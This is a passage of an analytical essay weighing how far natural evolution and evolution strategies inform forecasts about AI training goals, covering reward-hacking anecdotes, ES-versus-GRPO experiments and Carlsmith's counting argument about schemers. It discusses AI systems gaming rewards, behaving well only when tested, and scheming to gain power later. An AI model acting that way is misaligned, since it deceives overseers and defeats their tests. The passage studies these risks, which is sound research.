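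Managers, unlike genes, can also look ahead. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), Nelson and Winter describe firms as following settled rules most of the time but also searching for better ones. Alchian never denied that people pursue profit on purpose. So when firms behave profitably, we can't tell how much of that behavior competition produced and how much their managers worked out. This makes the success of markets weak evidence for what selection can achieve alone.

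Planning matters most when conditions change. If the price of butter doubles, a baker who sticks to her grandmother's recipe may keep selling croissants at a loss until she has to close, while one who watches her accounts will raise her prices or bake something else. An unstable market should therefore favour people who aim at profit, if they can tell what will be profitable. Alchian doubted that they usually can. He compared them to a short-sighted grasshopper on a heap of rocks, which can climb to the top of its own rock but may never find the top of the heap. An AI model with accurate information about how its developers score it may be better at predicting what will score well than people are at predicting what will be profitable. Training on varied tasks could then favour models that aim at the score itself.

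## Evolution run on computers, compared with gradient descent

Researchers who run evolution on a computer can train one neural network by mutation and selection and another by gradient descent on the same objective, then compare the results. Evidence from markets and human prehistory is harder to interpret, because managers plan, which makes it hard to tell what competition alone does to firms, and nobody can rerun prehistory with a different algorithm.

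### From random mutations to a slope

Let θ be one number in a genome, and let w(θ) be the fitness of a creature with that number. Each offspring gets θ + m, where m is a random mutation with an average of zero and a variance of v. If offspring survive in proportion to their fitness, the average mutation among the survivors is

E[m × w(θ + m)] / E[w(θ + m)]

where E means the average over all the mutations that could occur. When mutations are small, fitness is almost a straight line over their range, so w(θ + m) is about w(θ) + m × w′(θ), where w′ is the slope. The average of m is 0 and the average of m² is v, so the top of the fraction becomes v × w′(θ) and the bottom becomes w(θ). This gives

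average step ≈ v × w′(θ)/w(θ) = v × (slope of ln w)

Gradient descent follows the same rule if the loss is minus the logarithm of fitness and the step size is the variance of the mutations.

For example, if ln w is −θ²/2, the best value of θ is 0, and the slope at θ = 2 is −2. If half the offspring have θ = 1.9 and half have θ = 2.1, their average is 2 and their variance is 0.01. Their fitnesses are about 0.164 and 0.110, so about 60% of the survivors have θ = 1.9, and the average falls by about 0.02. If the mutations follow a bell curve instead, the exact average step is −vθ/(1 + v), where v is the variance. With a variance of 0.01, the step is −0.0198, close to the predicted −0.02. With a variance of 1, it is −1, only half the predicted −2, because many mutants have values of θ where the slope is different.

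For mutations of any size drawn from a bell curve, the rule becomes exact if we replace the fitness at θ with the average fitness of the mutants around θ. Selection with large mutations therefore climbs a blurred version of the fitness landscape, in which a tall but very narrow peak almost disappears.

Biologists know the many-trait version as Lande's equation, after the geneticist Russell Lande:

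Δz̄ = Gβ

Here Δz̄ lists the changes in the average of each trait, β lists the slopes of log average fitness, and G is a table of additive genetic variances and covariances. This equation extends the breeder's equation to several traits. Suppose arm length and leg length each have a variance of 1, with a covariance of 0.5. If selection favours longer legs with a slope of 0.1 and doesn't act directly on arm length, average leg length increases by 0.1 and average arm length by 0.05.

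### What the link leaves out

According to one proof that AI safety researchers have debated, natural selection is equivalent to stochastic gradient descent. This is the usual form of gradient descent, which computes each step from a random batch of training examples. In the proof, a parent leaves one exact copy and one mutant. The mutation is equally likely to point in any direction, and the fitter the mutant is, the more likely it is to replace the copy. Mutations that raise fitness therefore win more often than those that lower it, and mutations that leave fitness unchanged cancel out, so the average step points in the direction in which fitness rises fastest.

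The proof assumes tiny mutations, a fixed measure of fitness, no recombination (the mixing of genes from two parents), and enough time for each mutation to spread or die out before the next one appears. A second version allows recombination and several mutations at once, but only if the population never splits into separate species.

Critics accept that evolution's average step follows the slope, but object to calling it "equivalent" to gradient descent. One objection is that the noise differs. If every photo of a dog in snow raises two particular parameters of a network, and every photo of a dog on grass lowers both, random batches will move the two parameters up and down together, whereas random mutations would move them independently. Populations can also spread along several ridges at once and split, while a single network follows one path. And in nature, selection changes the fitness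 landscape as it goes, as with the trees that shade each other.

The most damaging objection to the proof is that its result was almost inevitable. If a method compares only nearby points and treats all directions alike, only the slope can make it prefer one direction. The proof would therefore cover nearly any local trial and error, so it is a poor guide to what is special about natural selection. The proof's author replied that the differences in noise and step size were minor details, but he also expects direct evidence about AI to replace the comparison on most specific questions. The proof does answer the claim that gradient descent can't resemble selection because it has no competing candidates. However, it gives only the average direction of the next small step, and two processes that match in that respect can still end up in different places after a million steps.

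Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, proved a related result using the Gillespie-Orr model from population genetics. In that model, a well-adapted organism meets a changed environment, and mutations are so rare that each succeeds or fails alone. The corresponding algorithm tries random changes to a network, scores each one separately, and keeps the best. If the loss is smooth and not flat, and the changes are tiny, the change it keeps approaches the gradient step as the number of tries goes to infinity.

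Finding a direction close to the steepest one by chance could take many tries. On a plane, one random direction in six lies within 30 degrees of the steepest. In three dimensions it is about one in 15, in ten dimensions one in 3,500, and in a hundred dimensions fewer than one in 10³⁰. Each random trial also yields only one number, however many parameters it changes. Gradient descent doesn't need to search this way, because a program can work backwards through the network and find the slope for every parameter in a single pass, with roughly twice the computation needed to produce an output.

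But a change can be useful without being close to the steepest direction. Kucharavy and colleagues evolved a network with 9,854 parameters to recognise handwritten digits, trying 20 random changes at each step. After 800 steps, the network identified more than 60% of digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Gradient descent gets small networks like this well above 90%.

### Creatures that fell over instead of walking

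*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and many colleagues, collects stories from people who had evolved things on computers. In the 1990s Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures to move fast, and some grew tall and fell over, which counted as moving. Another project used evolution to repair a program that sorted lists. One "repaired" program returned an empty list, which got a perfect score because nothing in it was out of order.

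Charles Ofria worked with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to stop them evolving to copy themselves faster. His system measured each new mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Speeds rose anyway, because the organisms had evolved not to copy themselves when they received the test environment's inputs. Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment, and organisms evolved that used their faster method only some of the time, so some of them passed by luck.

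Like Tryon's rats, these programs didn't understand what a test was, but Ofria's organisms behaved differently when they were in one. An AI system could therefore come to behave well only during tests, without ever planning to deceive its developers, if something in the tests distinguishes them from ordinary use.

Lehman and colleagues asked for surprising stories, so we can't use their collection to estimate how often evolution exploits faulty scoring. Reinforcement learning can also exploit it. In 2016 OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a program on a boat-racing game, and the boat circled a lagoon collecting points instead of finishing the race. To find out whether one algorithm exploits faulty scoring more than another, researchers have to test both with the same scoring rule.

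### Language models tuned by mutation

Several teams have now done this with language models, using a method called an evolution strategy. In each round, the program makes N copies of the current model and adds random noise to every parameter in each copy. It scores the copies and then updates the model:

θ becomes θ + α × (1/N) × Σ Zᵢmᵢ

Here mᵢ is the noise in copy i, Zᵢ is the number of standard deviations by which that copy's score exceeds the average, and α sets the step size. The update adds noise from copies that score above average to the model and subtracts noise from those that score below. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that in the basic form of the method, which uses raw scores, the expected step is the slope of the blurred reward. This matches the exact rule for large mutations, except that it uses the reward instead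 of the logarithm of fitness.

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with GRPO, a common kind of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to the same question and gradient steps make the better ones more probable. In one experiment, both methods trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, to give short answers. The reward depended only on how close an answer's length was to that of a short correct answer. If the task was to name a primary colour and the reference answer was "Red", then "#@!" would get full marks, while "Blue" would lose a point for its extra letter.

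Under GRPO the model sometimes did produce meaningless symbols. Qiu and colleagues could prevent this by adding a penalty for drifting away from the original model's answers. The evolution strategy had no such penalty, and they saw no nonsense from it. The table gives the averages and standard deviations over four runs of each setting. (For the two settings that led to nonsense, the averages cover only models that didn't produce it.)

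| Method | Penalty for drift | Reward | Drift from original model | Nonsense answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | None | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | In some cases |
| GRPO | 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | In some cases |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | None seen |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | None seen |
| Evolution, less noise | None | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | None seen |
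| Evolution, more noise | None | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | None seen |

The evolution strategy also gave more consistent results. Qiu and colleagues report that GRPO's rewards varied 15.5 times as much between runs, but this compares GRPO's most variable setting with evolution's least variable one. If we compare the settings that gave each method its highest reward, the ratio is still about five.

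Qiu and colleagues suggest that the nonsense is absent because an evolution strategy rewards a neighbourhood of similar models. As an invented example, suppose one model gets a reward of 1 by a trick, but 80% of slightly altered copies lose the trick and get nothing. The copies' average reward is 0.2. An honest model that gets 0.9, and whose copies get about 0.88, does much better when the copies are scored. They call this explanation a hypothesis and say it still needs direct evidence.

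If they are right, the method protects only against fragile tricks. Sims's tall creatures would have kept falling over after almost any small mutation, so an evolution strategy would probably find that kind of trick as easily as it finds intended solutions. Flattering users may be a robust trick too, since there are many ways to do it. The experiment covers one model and one very odd reward, and the follow-up studies of 2026 focused on accuracy and forgetting. So we shouldn't conclude that evolution is generally less prone to exploiting rewards than reinforcement learning.

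### Accuracy and forgetting

Qiu and colleagues also trained models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. Evolution beat reinforcement learning on all seven models, raising accuracy by an average of 36 percentage points, compared with about 21 for GRPO. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, found almost the reverse with two small models on four tasks, including Countdown. GRPO scored higher than evolution in seven of the eight comparisons, mostly by a few points.

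The two teams may disagree because the first did not get the best results from reinforcement learning, although it did search for good settings. With Llama 3.2 1B on Countdown, evolution scored about the same in both studies, 16.8% in the first and 15.2% in the second, but GRPO reached at most 14.5% in the first and 37.6% in the second. The same weakness could have affected the first team's experiment with short answers.

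Abdi and colleagues also tested whether the training damaged other abilities. They used HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a short description. As they trained a model on Countdown with an evolution strategy, its HellaSwag score eventually fell about 10% below its best, and it kept falling after the model had stopped improving at Countdown. The HellaSwag score of the model trained with GRPO stayed steady.

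In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on Countdown, mathematics, chemistry and reading questions, one after another, using either evolution or GRPO, a gradient-based method. After all four, the evolved model had lost 3.7 points on a general knowledge test, while the GRPO model had gained 0.8. On an instruction-following test, though, the evolved model had gained 2.2 points and the GRPO model had lost 1.3.

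Ba and colleagues think Abdi's team mistook overfitting for forgetting, because it used only 200 training examples, one model and one test of old abilities. With larger training sets, Ba and colleagues found that evolved models generally kept their other abilities. Together, the three studies suggest that forgetting depends on the amount of training and data. Hoy and colleagues, for example, saw much more forgetting after 300 rounds per task than after 100.

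Hoy and colleagues ran each method three times with different random choices. Just after training on chemistry, the evolved models' chemistry scores had a standard deviation of 1.0 points, against 7.3 for the GRPO models. Part of this gap must come from measurement, because even before training, the model's mathematics scores varied by 4.0 points in the GRPO runs and 0.35 in the evolution runs. The pattern also reversed for Countdown, the first task, where final scores varied by 8.8 points among the evolved models and 3.8 among the GRPO models. Evolution seems to give consistent results on the task currently being rewarded and less consistent results on tasks that are no longer rewarded. Consistency on tasks that are not being rewarded may matter more for safety, because no reward covers everything a model does.

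### A long walk in useless directions

Evolution changed the parameters far more than GRPO did, and Hoy and colleagues have a good explanation. With only 30 copies and billions of parameters, the noise that gets added to any one parameter has almost nothing to do with whether that parameter matters. So most parameters take a random walk. After T rounds, the expected squared distance from the starting point is

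α² × T × d/N

where d is the number of parameters. With their settings (α = 0.00075, N = 30 and d about 4 billion), the distance should be about 86.6 after 100 rounds and 173.2 after 400. They measured 87.3 and 173.0. The GRPO models had moved only 1.0 and 1.8.

By another of their formulas, at most about eight parts in a billion of the squared distance covered in one step come from movement up the slope. Yet the evolved models did about as well on the tasks. This is possible because movement in most directions has no effect on the score. Ba and colleagues checked this by undoing the smaller changes in their evolved models, which still performed about as well with roughly 80–90% of the changed parameters restored to their old values.

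The computation needed for random trials therefore depends on the number of directions that matter rather than on the number of parameters, which can be far larger. Earlier researchers had used populations of 10,000 or more for networks with a few million parameters, but Qiu and colleagues needed only 30 copies. Ba and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer. With 16 copies instead of 64, a model with half a billion parameters lost 0.035 of its reward, while one with 3 billion lost only 0.003.

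But gradient descent had already trained all of these models on huge amounts of text before evolution adjusted them. It may be easy to find a small change that improves a model that can already do arithmetic, but hopeless to find one that improves a network with random weights. Natural selection had no trained model to start from, so these experiments are more like breeding from an advanced animal than like the origin of intelligence.

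### Biases the two processes may share

An inductive bias is the tendency of a process to find some solutions rather than others that score equally well. The experiments suggest at least one difference. Ba and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on school mathematics and then gave it 32 attempts at each question in a hard science test. The original model got at least one attempt right on 90.4% of the questions, the GRPO version on 88.4%, and the evolved version on 95.5%. GRPO had the best score for single attempts, so it seems to have made the model more accurate but less varied. (Variety is especially helpful here because the test is multiple choice, and anyone who guessed 32 times would nearly always hit the right option. On Countdown, where guessing rarely works, GRPO did slightly better even with 32 attempts.)

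Evolution and gradient descent may share a bias towards solutions that survive small changes. Claus Wilke and colleagues showed this for evolution in 2001 with 40 pairs of populations of self-copying programs. One population in each pair had four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 pairs, the programs that had evolved with less mutation copied themselves more than 1.5 times as fast as their counterparts. When the two kinds competed at high enough mutation rates, the slower programs won in all 12 pairs, because mutations did them less harm.

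In gradient descent, the noise from random batches can play a similar role, pushing a network out of narrow valleys and into flat regions where small changes hardly affect the loss. Many researchers have hoped that networks in flat regions also cope better with new situations. Kucharavy and colleagues found that such networks were better at reading blurred or corrupted digits, but not at learning digits they had never seen. Their networks also differed in size and training settings, so this is a weak test. A robust network may also pursue the wrong goal, so even firm evidence that evolution and gradient descent both favor flat regions wouldn't tell us which goals training produces.

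A second similarity is that both processes have side effects, like the longer arms in the example of Lande's equation. Rewarding one behaviour in a neural network changes another if the same parameters affect both. Suppose behaviour A has slopes of 1 and 2 with respect to two parameters, and behaviour B has slopes of 2 and 0. A training step of size 0.1 towards more of A raises the parameters by 0.1 and 0.2. Behaviour A then rises by 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5, and B rises by 0.2 although nobody rewarded it. Developers can in principle compute these slopes before they train, but the resulting predictions are reliable only for small steps, because the slopes change during training, as G does when a population evolves.

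Some researchers suggest that evolution and gradient descent both learn which changes are likely to be useful. Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved small logic circuits in 2005, alternating between two goals every 20 generations. The goals shared some sub-problems, and the circuits evolved a separate part for each sub-problem, so a few mutations were enough to switch from one goal to the other. Circuits that evolved under a single goal usually lacked such parts. A neural network trained on varied tasks likewise develops features that are useful for many tasks, which makes some later changes much easier to learn than others.

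This effect is probably weak in nature. A gene that makes future mutations more useful gives no immediate advantage by doing so, and recombination may separate it from those mutations before they appear. Biologists therefore tend to expect that when such genes spread, it is because they have some other, immediate benefit. Training has no recombination, and developers deliberately switch between tasks, so the effect could be stronger in AI than in animals. If so, a model might keep parts of a behaviour that its developers had trained away, and a little further training on something else could bring the behaviour back.

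## How much one process can show about many training algorithms

Anyone with enough computers can run an evolution strategy a hundred times and count how often it goes wrong, but human evolution happened only once. The table compares human evolution with gradient descent and with the other processes that forecasters base their arguments on.

| Process | What it alters | Who sets the objective | How detailed the feedback is | Independent runs | Does the product go on learning? |
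|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human evolution | Genomes | Nobody | One result per life | One | Yes, until death |
| Learning in a lifetime | Connections in a brain | Natural selection, through the reward circuits | Many rewards a day | Billions, on nearly the same genome | Yes |
| Culture | Customs and skills | Nobody | Who copies whom, often years later | Thousands of societies, many in contact | Customs don't, but their followers do |
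| Breeding | Animals' genomes | The breeder | One decision per animal | Dozens of species, many breeds | Yes, within narrow limits |
| Markets | Firms' methods and size | Nobody, though laws and customers affect what pays | One profit figure per firm | Many industries under similar laws | Yes |
| Evolution strategies | A model's weights | Engineers | One score per altered copy | As many as engineers can pay for | Usually not |
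| Gradient descent | A model's weights | Engineers | A slope for every parameter at every step | Many, mostly on similar networks and text | Usually not |

The biggest difficulty for the argument from human evolution is that it rests on one case. The about eight billion people alive don't count as separate cases, because the same history of natural selection shaped them all. The algorithms that might train very capable AI include gradient descent on text, several kinds of reinforcement learning, evolution strategies, the brain-like designs that Byrnes expects, and others that nobody has invented. A forecaster who argues from people to all of these is generalising from one case to a large class of algorithms, most of which nobody has built.

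### What one failure is worth

Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether a future training algorithm will produce an AI that doesn't pursue its training objective. Before looking at any evidence, she gives this a probability of m, and she gives the same probability to human evolution having failed in the same way. How much the human case should change her estimate depends on r, the correlation between the two failures, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always happen together.

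The probability that both processes fail is m² + r × m(1 − m). Dividing this by m, the probability that evolution fails, gives the probability that training fails if evolution did:

m + r(1 − m)

If m is 0.5, the human case leaves the probability at 0.50 when r is 0, and raises it to 0.525 when r is 0.05 and to 0.67 when r is 1/3.

An r of 1/3 follows from assuming that all optimisation processes fail at the same rate, and that every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. By Laplace's rule of succession, a forecaster who has seen one failure in one trial should then put the probability that the next trial fails at 2/3. These assumptions are reasonable for someone who knows nothing about evolution or AI training except that both are optimisation processes. Anyone who knows more should adjust r up or down.

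Adding breeding, culture, markets and childhood learning helps less than one might hope, because their results are correlated with each other too. If every pair among n cases has correlation r, the cases are as informative about the average as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. Five cases with a correlation of 0.6 count as 5/3.4, or about 1.5. Even a million such cases would count as fewer than 1.7. A high correlation is plausible here because human brains do the learning, the copying, the choosing of bulls and the running of firms, so a peculiarity of human brains could affect four of the five.

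The same formula shows why the number of people matters little. If any two people's attitudes to spreading their genes have a correlation of 0.9, eight billion people count as 1.1 independent cases.

These calculations assume that evolution failed, but whether it did depends on the objective one attributes to it. If evolution succeeded, the probability that training fails drops to m(1 − r), or 0.33 when m is 0.5 and r is 1/3. A forecaster who is 80% sure that the human case is a failure should therefore put the probability that training fails at 0.8 × 0.67 + 0.2 × 0.33 = 0.60. If she is only 50% sure, her estimate stays at its starting value of 0.50.

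### Landmines for hubcaps

A high r requires a shared cause. Some suggested causes of people's indifference to their genes probably also operate in AI training, such as the need to build on existing machinery and the fact that simple drives take less computation. Others don't, such as rewards that arrive thirty years late and ancestors who had never heard of genes. Because the formula is linear in r, a forecaster who can't decide between these explanations can average the values of r they imply. If she thinks r is 0.6 if the cause is shared and 0 if it isn't, and finds the two equally likely, she should use 0.3.

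Pope argues that the sudden growth of human abilities is practically no evidence that AI abilities will grow suddenly too. He imagines engineers who are warned that bigger cars will burst into flames, because cars from an earlier company, EVO-Inc., sometimes exploded. The engineers find that EVO-Inc. had fitted its cars with landmines in place of hubcaps. Other car makers can avoid the explosions by leaving out the landmines, since cars have no general tendency to explode.

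Taking lessons from EVO-Inc. could even do harm. Engineers who studied its crash records might put armour between the driver and the wheels to stop flying fragments, and neglect the fuel tank. Pope says an AI developer who wanted to repeat the human jump by the same mechanism would have to do several strange things: build a learner whose own objective doesn't include human values, give it about a billion times as much optimisation as the process that built it, and let it run without supervision.

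Mowshowitz answered that EVO-Inc. would be informative, because if a company that fitted its cars with landmines also dominated the market and made the best cars in the world, we would have reason to doubt that companies notice obvious dangers. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* he adds that Pope's standard would rule out most arguments from reference classes, since one can nearly always find a difference in mechanism. Pope replied that in most pairs of facts, neither is evidence about the other, as with the dust on his pillow and North Korea's nuclear programme. He is willing to draw lessons from human brains because he thinks the causes they share with AI systems play similar roles in both.

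Mowshowitz's answer works for the cars because EVO-Inc. and its rivals are all companies, with managers who might overlook things. Natural selection had no managers, so its waste of what individuals learned is not evidence of whether AI developers are careful. But Pope's conclusion requires that we understand the mechanism and that AI development lacks it. Kulveit's doubts about how the human jump happened apply to the first requirement. People's goals are even harder to explain, and several of the proposed causes would also be present in training, so an r near zero is easier to defend for the jump than for the goals.

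### When an analogy supports a conclusion

Philosophers have asked how much we can learn about one thing from its similarity to another. *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes how the philosopher of science Mary Hesse set out an analogy as a table with two columns, one for each thing being compared. Each row lists a similarity, such as that Earth and Mars both orbit the Sun. The most important relations are within each column, between a thing's known features and the feature in question, such as whether it supports life.

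Hesse's main requirement is that the relations within the first column be causal. An example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein shows what goes wrong otherwise. "Has the same colour as", applied to swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is the same length as", applied to lines. For example, if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to conclude that lines of the same length do too, because the logical rules have nothing to do with why swans gather.

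The mathematics that links selection and gradient descent could mislead in the same way. Both processes tend to climb a slope, but this supports a conclusion about goals only if climbing a slope is what gave people goals of their own. Hesse also requires that the two things being compared not differ in any feature essential to the result. If people ignore their genes because their ancestors did not know about them, the analogy fails this test for a language model that has read about its own training.

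Hesse's causal requirement may be too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" in laboratories, including its colour, its crooked path and its ability to melt metals. Metal points attract the fluid, so he suggested that they would also attract lightning. He was right, though he couldn't say what caused the attraction. He still wanted a test, and wrote, "Let the experiment be made." Similarly, Darwin wrote in 1860 that the analogy with breeding made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree", and he rested his case on how many facts the hypothesis explained.

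The philosopher John Norton doubts that any general rule could separate good analogies from bad ones. He thinks each analogy gets its force from some particular fact about the things compared (Bartha 2020, *Norton's material theory of analogy*). For evolution and AI training, the best candidate is that both usually score what a creature or model does, not why it does it. This fact supports the conclusion that a creature or model can do well for reasons that were never scored. It doesn't show which reasons those will be or how often they will lead to harm.

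### Running the same process again

Repeating a process is a more direct way to find out how much one result can tell us about the next. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski put the same strain of *E. coli*, a gut bacterium, into twelve flasks. Every day his team moved a hundredth of each population into fresh liquid containing a little glucose, and every 500 generations they froze a sample. All twelve populations evolved to grow much faster than their ancestor, developed larger cells, and lost the ability to live on ribose, another sugar.

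The liquid also contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't eat when oxygen is present. After about 31,000 generations, one population began to eat it. None of the other eleven had done so after more than twice as long. In 2008 Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski reported restarting the unusual population from its frozen samples. A few of the restarts evolved citrate eaters again, but only those from samples frozen at generation 20,000 or later. Earlier mutations had apparently made the ability more likely to evolve.

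Different conditions can make such a rare result common. In 2016 Scott Minnich's group at the University of Idaho selected directly for growth on citrate and got dozens of citrate-eating strains, some within a hundred generations. So Lenski's one success in twelve populations measures how often citrate eating evolves in his flasks, not how hard it is for *E. coli* in general. Similarly, the share of training runs that go wrong under one reward may be a poor guide to the share under another.

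Machine learning researchers can repeat a training run far more often, changing only the random seed, which determines the network's initial weights and the order of its training examples. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained networks to recognise small pictures of things like frogs and lorries, with 60,000 runs for each of four lengths of training. After the longest training, the networks got 94.42% of the test pictures right on average, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points.

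Almost all of this difference was luck. When Jordan divided the test pictures into two halves, the network with the highest score on one half was no better than average on the other. Networks with nearly the same overall score made different mistakes. About 36.2% of them recognised one difficult picture and 60.7% recognised another. If the two results were independent, 21.97% (0.362 × 0.607) would have recognised both, and 21.83% did. A network's result on one of these pictures therefore didn't help predict its result on the other.

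The main exceptions were unstable training and test pictures that differed in kind from the training pictures. In both cases, some networks really were better than others. Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen had found an example with language in 2020. They trained an early language model, BERT, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every version scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on sentences like those in training. But on questions such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies that the lawyer visited the doctor, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

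In 2025, Oskar van der Wal and colleagues compared fifty training runs of small language models and found that training mostly went the same way whatever the random seed, with a few outliers. Hoy and colleagues' evolved models were less consistent on tasks that no longer earned reward. Runs of one algorithm seem to produce models that behave similarly on whatever the score covers and differ more elsewhere. If that also holds for goals, a company could train a model twice and get two equally good assistants that behave differently once they have real power. But most of these runs share an algorithm, a type of network and their training data, so they can't show what a quite different algorithm would produce.

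### Runs that somebody chose

Developers try several training algorithms and keep the ones whose products they like. Nobody chose natural selection this way. How much this choice helps depends, again, on how correlated the algorithms' failures are. Suppose ten algorithms each have a 50% chance of producing bad goals, and developers can always recognise bad goals. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 1 in 1,024. If they are perfectly correlated, the chance is 1 in 2, the same as with a single algorithm.

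Real tests are imperfect. Suppose half of all models are bad, and a test never rejects a good model and catches 80% of the bad ones. A model that passes then has a 17% chance of being bad, because 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5) is about 0.17. If the test catches only 10% of bad models, perhaps because the models can detect when they are being tested, a model that passes is still 47% likely to be bad. Developers also choose algorithms for profit, so they may keep a bad model that pleases customers. The algorithms in use may therefore be safer or more dangerous than a typical one, depending on what their developers can detect and what they care about.

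Human evolution is also a biased sample, because we could only observe a history in which intelligence appeared and didn't die out early. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined this problem in 2012 as it applies to the argument that engineers can produce human intelligence because evolution did. Even if intelligence arose on only one planet in a trillion, everyone who wondered about it would live on such a planet, so our own existence is a poor guide to how easily evolution produces minds like ours.

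Our survival is similarly weak evidence of how often intelligent species survive. If nine out of ten intelligent species lost interest in having young and vanished before they learned to write, members of the tenth would still see their own species thriving. They would see much the same if only one in ten vanished. (Philosophers disagree about whether we should favour the second possibility because it contains more observers.) This weakens Cannell's argument from the success of the human species.

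Observer selection weakens the pessimists' evidence less. People could have existed and asked these questions whether or not they had come to care about their genes, so our existence didn't guarantee either outcome. Observer selection does mean that the only case we can examine is a species clever enough to invent contraception, but that is the kind of case one would want for forecasts about very capable AI.

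### Different values every time

On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares say that evolution run twice from about the jellyfish stage would almost certainly give different results. In the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, they say that any method of growing a superintelligence, even one that resembles nothing in biology, will probably run into complications.

We can call one process very unpredictable and still consistently predict the result of all the others, if the possible results vary widely and few of them are acceptable. If someone throws a dart with her eyes shut, for example, nobody can predict where it will land, but it will very probably miss the bullseye.

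If another run of evolution would have produced different values, then what people want is a weak guide to what an AI will want. The prediction that training will miss good goals must then rest on how few of the possible sets of goals are good. Suppose people could live with ten out of 1,000 possible sets. If all are equally likely, training misses those ten 99% of the time. If training makes each of the ten a hundred times as likely as each of the others, it misses them only about half the time (990/1,990 ≈ 0.50). We can't learn from evolution which of these calculations applies to an algorithm that a developer designed and tested.

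Reruns can also turn out alike in some respects. Lenski's twelve populations acquired many different mutations, but all of them became good at what he was selecting for. Most birds and mammals look after their young, though their last common ancestor, over 300 million years ago, probably did so little or not at all. Natural selection therefore seems to have produced parental care at least twice, using different hormones and behaviour. So a rerun might well contain parents who care about their young, even if it contained no music or jokes. Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly reply that gradient descent might find some other way to earn the same reward.

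The claim that there will be complications is nearly certain if it only means that something unexpected will happen, since that is true of building most bridges. It supports the forecast of disaster only if the complications are fatal and developers can't correct them in time. Neither the variety of possible histories nor the single history we have can establish that.

### Counting possible goals

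The idea that good goals are a small target is a counting argument. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) has the most careful discussion of such an argument. It asks whether training will produce "schemers", models that do well in training as a way of gaining power later. Suppose a company rewards a model for collecting gold coins. A model could score well because it wants gold coins, something that nearly always goes along with them, or the reward itself. These goals are all fairly specific, whereas a schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness, so long as it wants them far into the future and expects good scores to help it get them.

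There are therefore many more goals that would make a model a schemer than goals that would make it do well in training for another reason. Carlsmith's "strict counting argument" concludes that training will produce a schemer unless we know a reason it won't. He doesn't rely on this version because it ignores how strongly training selects, just as counting the possible arrangements of car parts, nearly all of which aren't cars, ignores how factories select the ones that are.

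Carlsmith gives an invented example in which schemer-like goals outnumber the others by 2¹⁰⁰ to one. If each step of gradient descent can halve the set of remaining goals, a hundred steps are enough to overcome those odds, and a large training run may have more than a million steps. But a step can do this only if it favours one kind of goal over the other, and a schemer is by definition a model that scores well. He hopes scheming will lower the score slightly, because a schemer has to spend effort working out how to serve its real goal and looking for chances to escape.

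Carlsmith compares predicting whether training will produce a schemer to guessing where Bob ate. If the town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, that is some evidence that Bob ate Chinese food, but it doesn't settle the matter, because he may prefer Mexican. On these grounds, Carlsmith accepts a "hazy" version of the counting argument, in which the large number of schemer-like goals is a reason to take scheming seriously. He puts the chance of scheming at about 25% for an AI that is somewhat more capable than humans, pursues goals, understands its own situation, and was trained with standard methods.

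Nora Belrose and Pope reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* with a parallel argument. A network that has learned the pattern in its training data must give specific answers to new questions, while one that has only memorised the data could answer them in any way. By this reasoning, training should produce memorisers because they are far more numerous, but that conclusion is false.

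They apply this to a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. The number of ways to answer every pair and still get the 992 examples right has more than 430 million digits. Almost all of those ways get nearly every other pair wrong, but the network still learned to add. It could have learned something else, since Tom Goldstein and colleagues have deliberately trained networks that were nearly perfect on their training data but no better than guessing on new data.

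Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome unless there is a reason to favour some. Its results depend on how one describes the outcomes. The forum post *counting arguments in ai safety* illustrates this with a puzzle by the mathematician Joseph Bertrand. A chord is a straight line between two points on a circle. Bertrand asked how likely a random chord is to be longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The chance is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two end points at random, 1/2 if one picks a random radius and then a random point on it for the chord to cross at a right angle, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle.

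A commenter under the post objected that friendly goals would be a tiny share of possible goals by any measure that didn't have friendliness built in. The author answered that perhaps very few of the DNA sequences that could produce something as clever as a mouse would give it legs, since most might produce blobs of brain. Yet clever animals with legs are common because selection favours legs, so a feature can be rare among the possibilities and still be a common result. The commenter can still reply that nobody has shown that training favours friendliness as natural selection favours legs.

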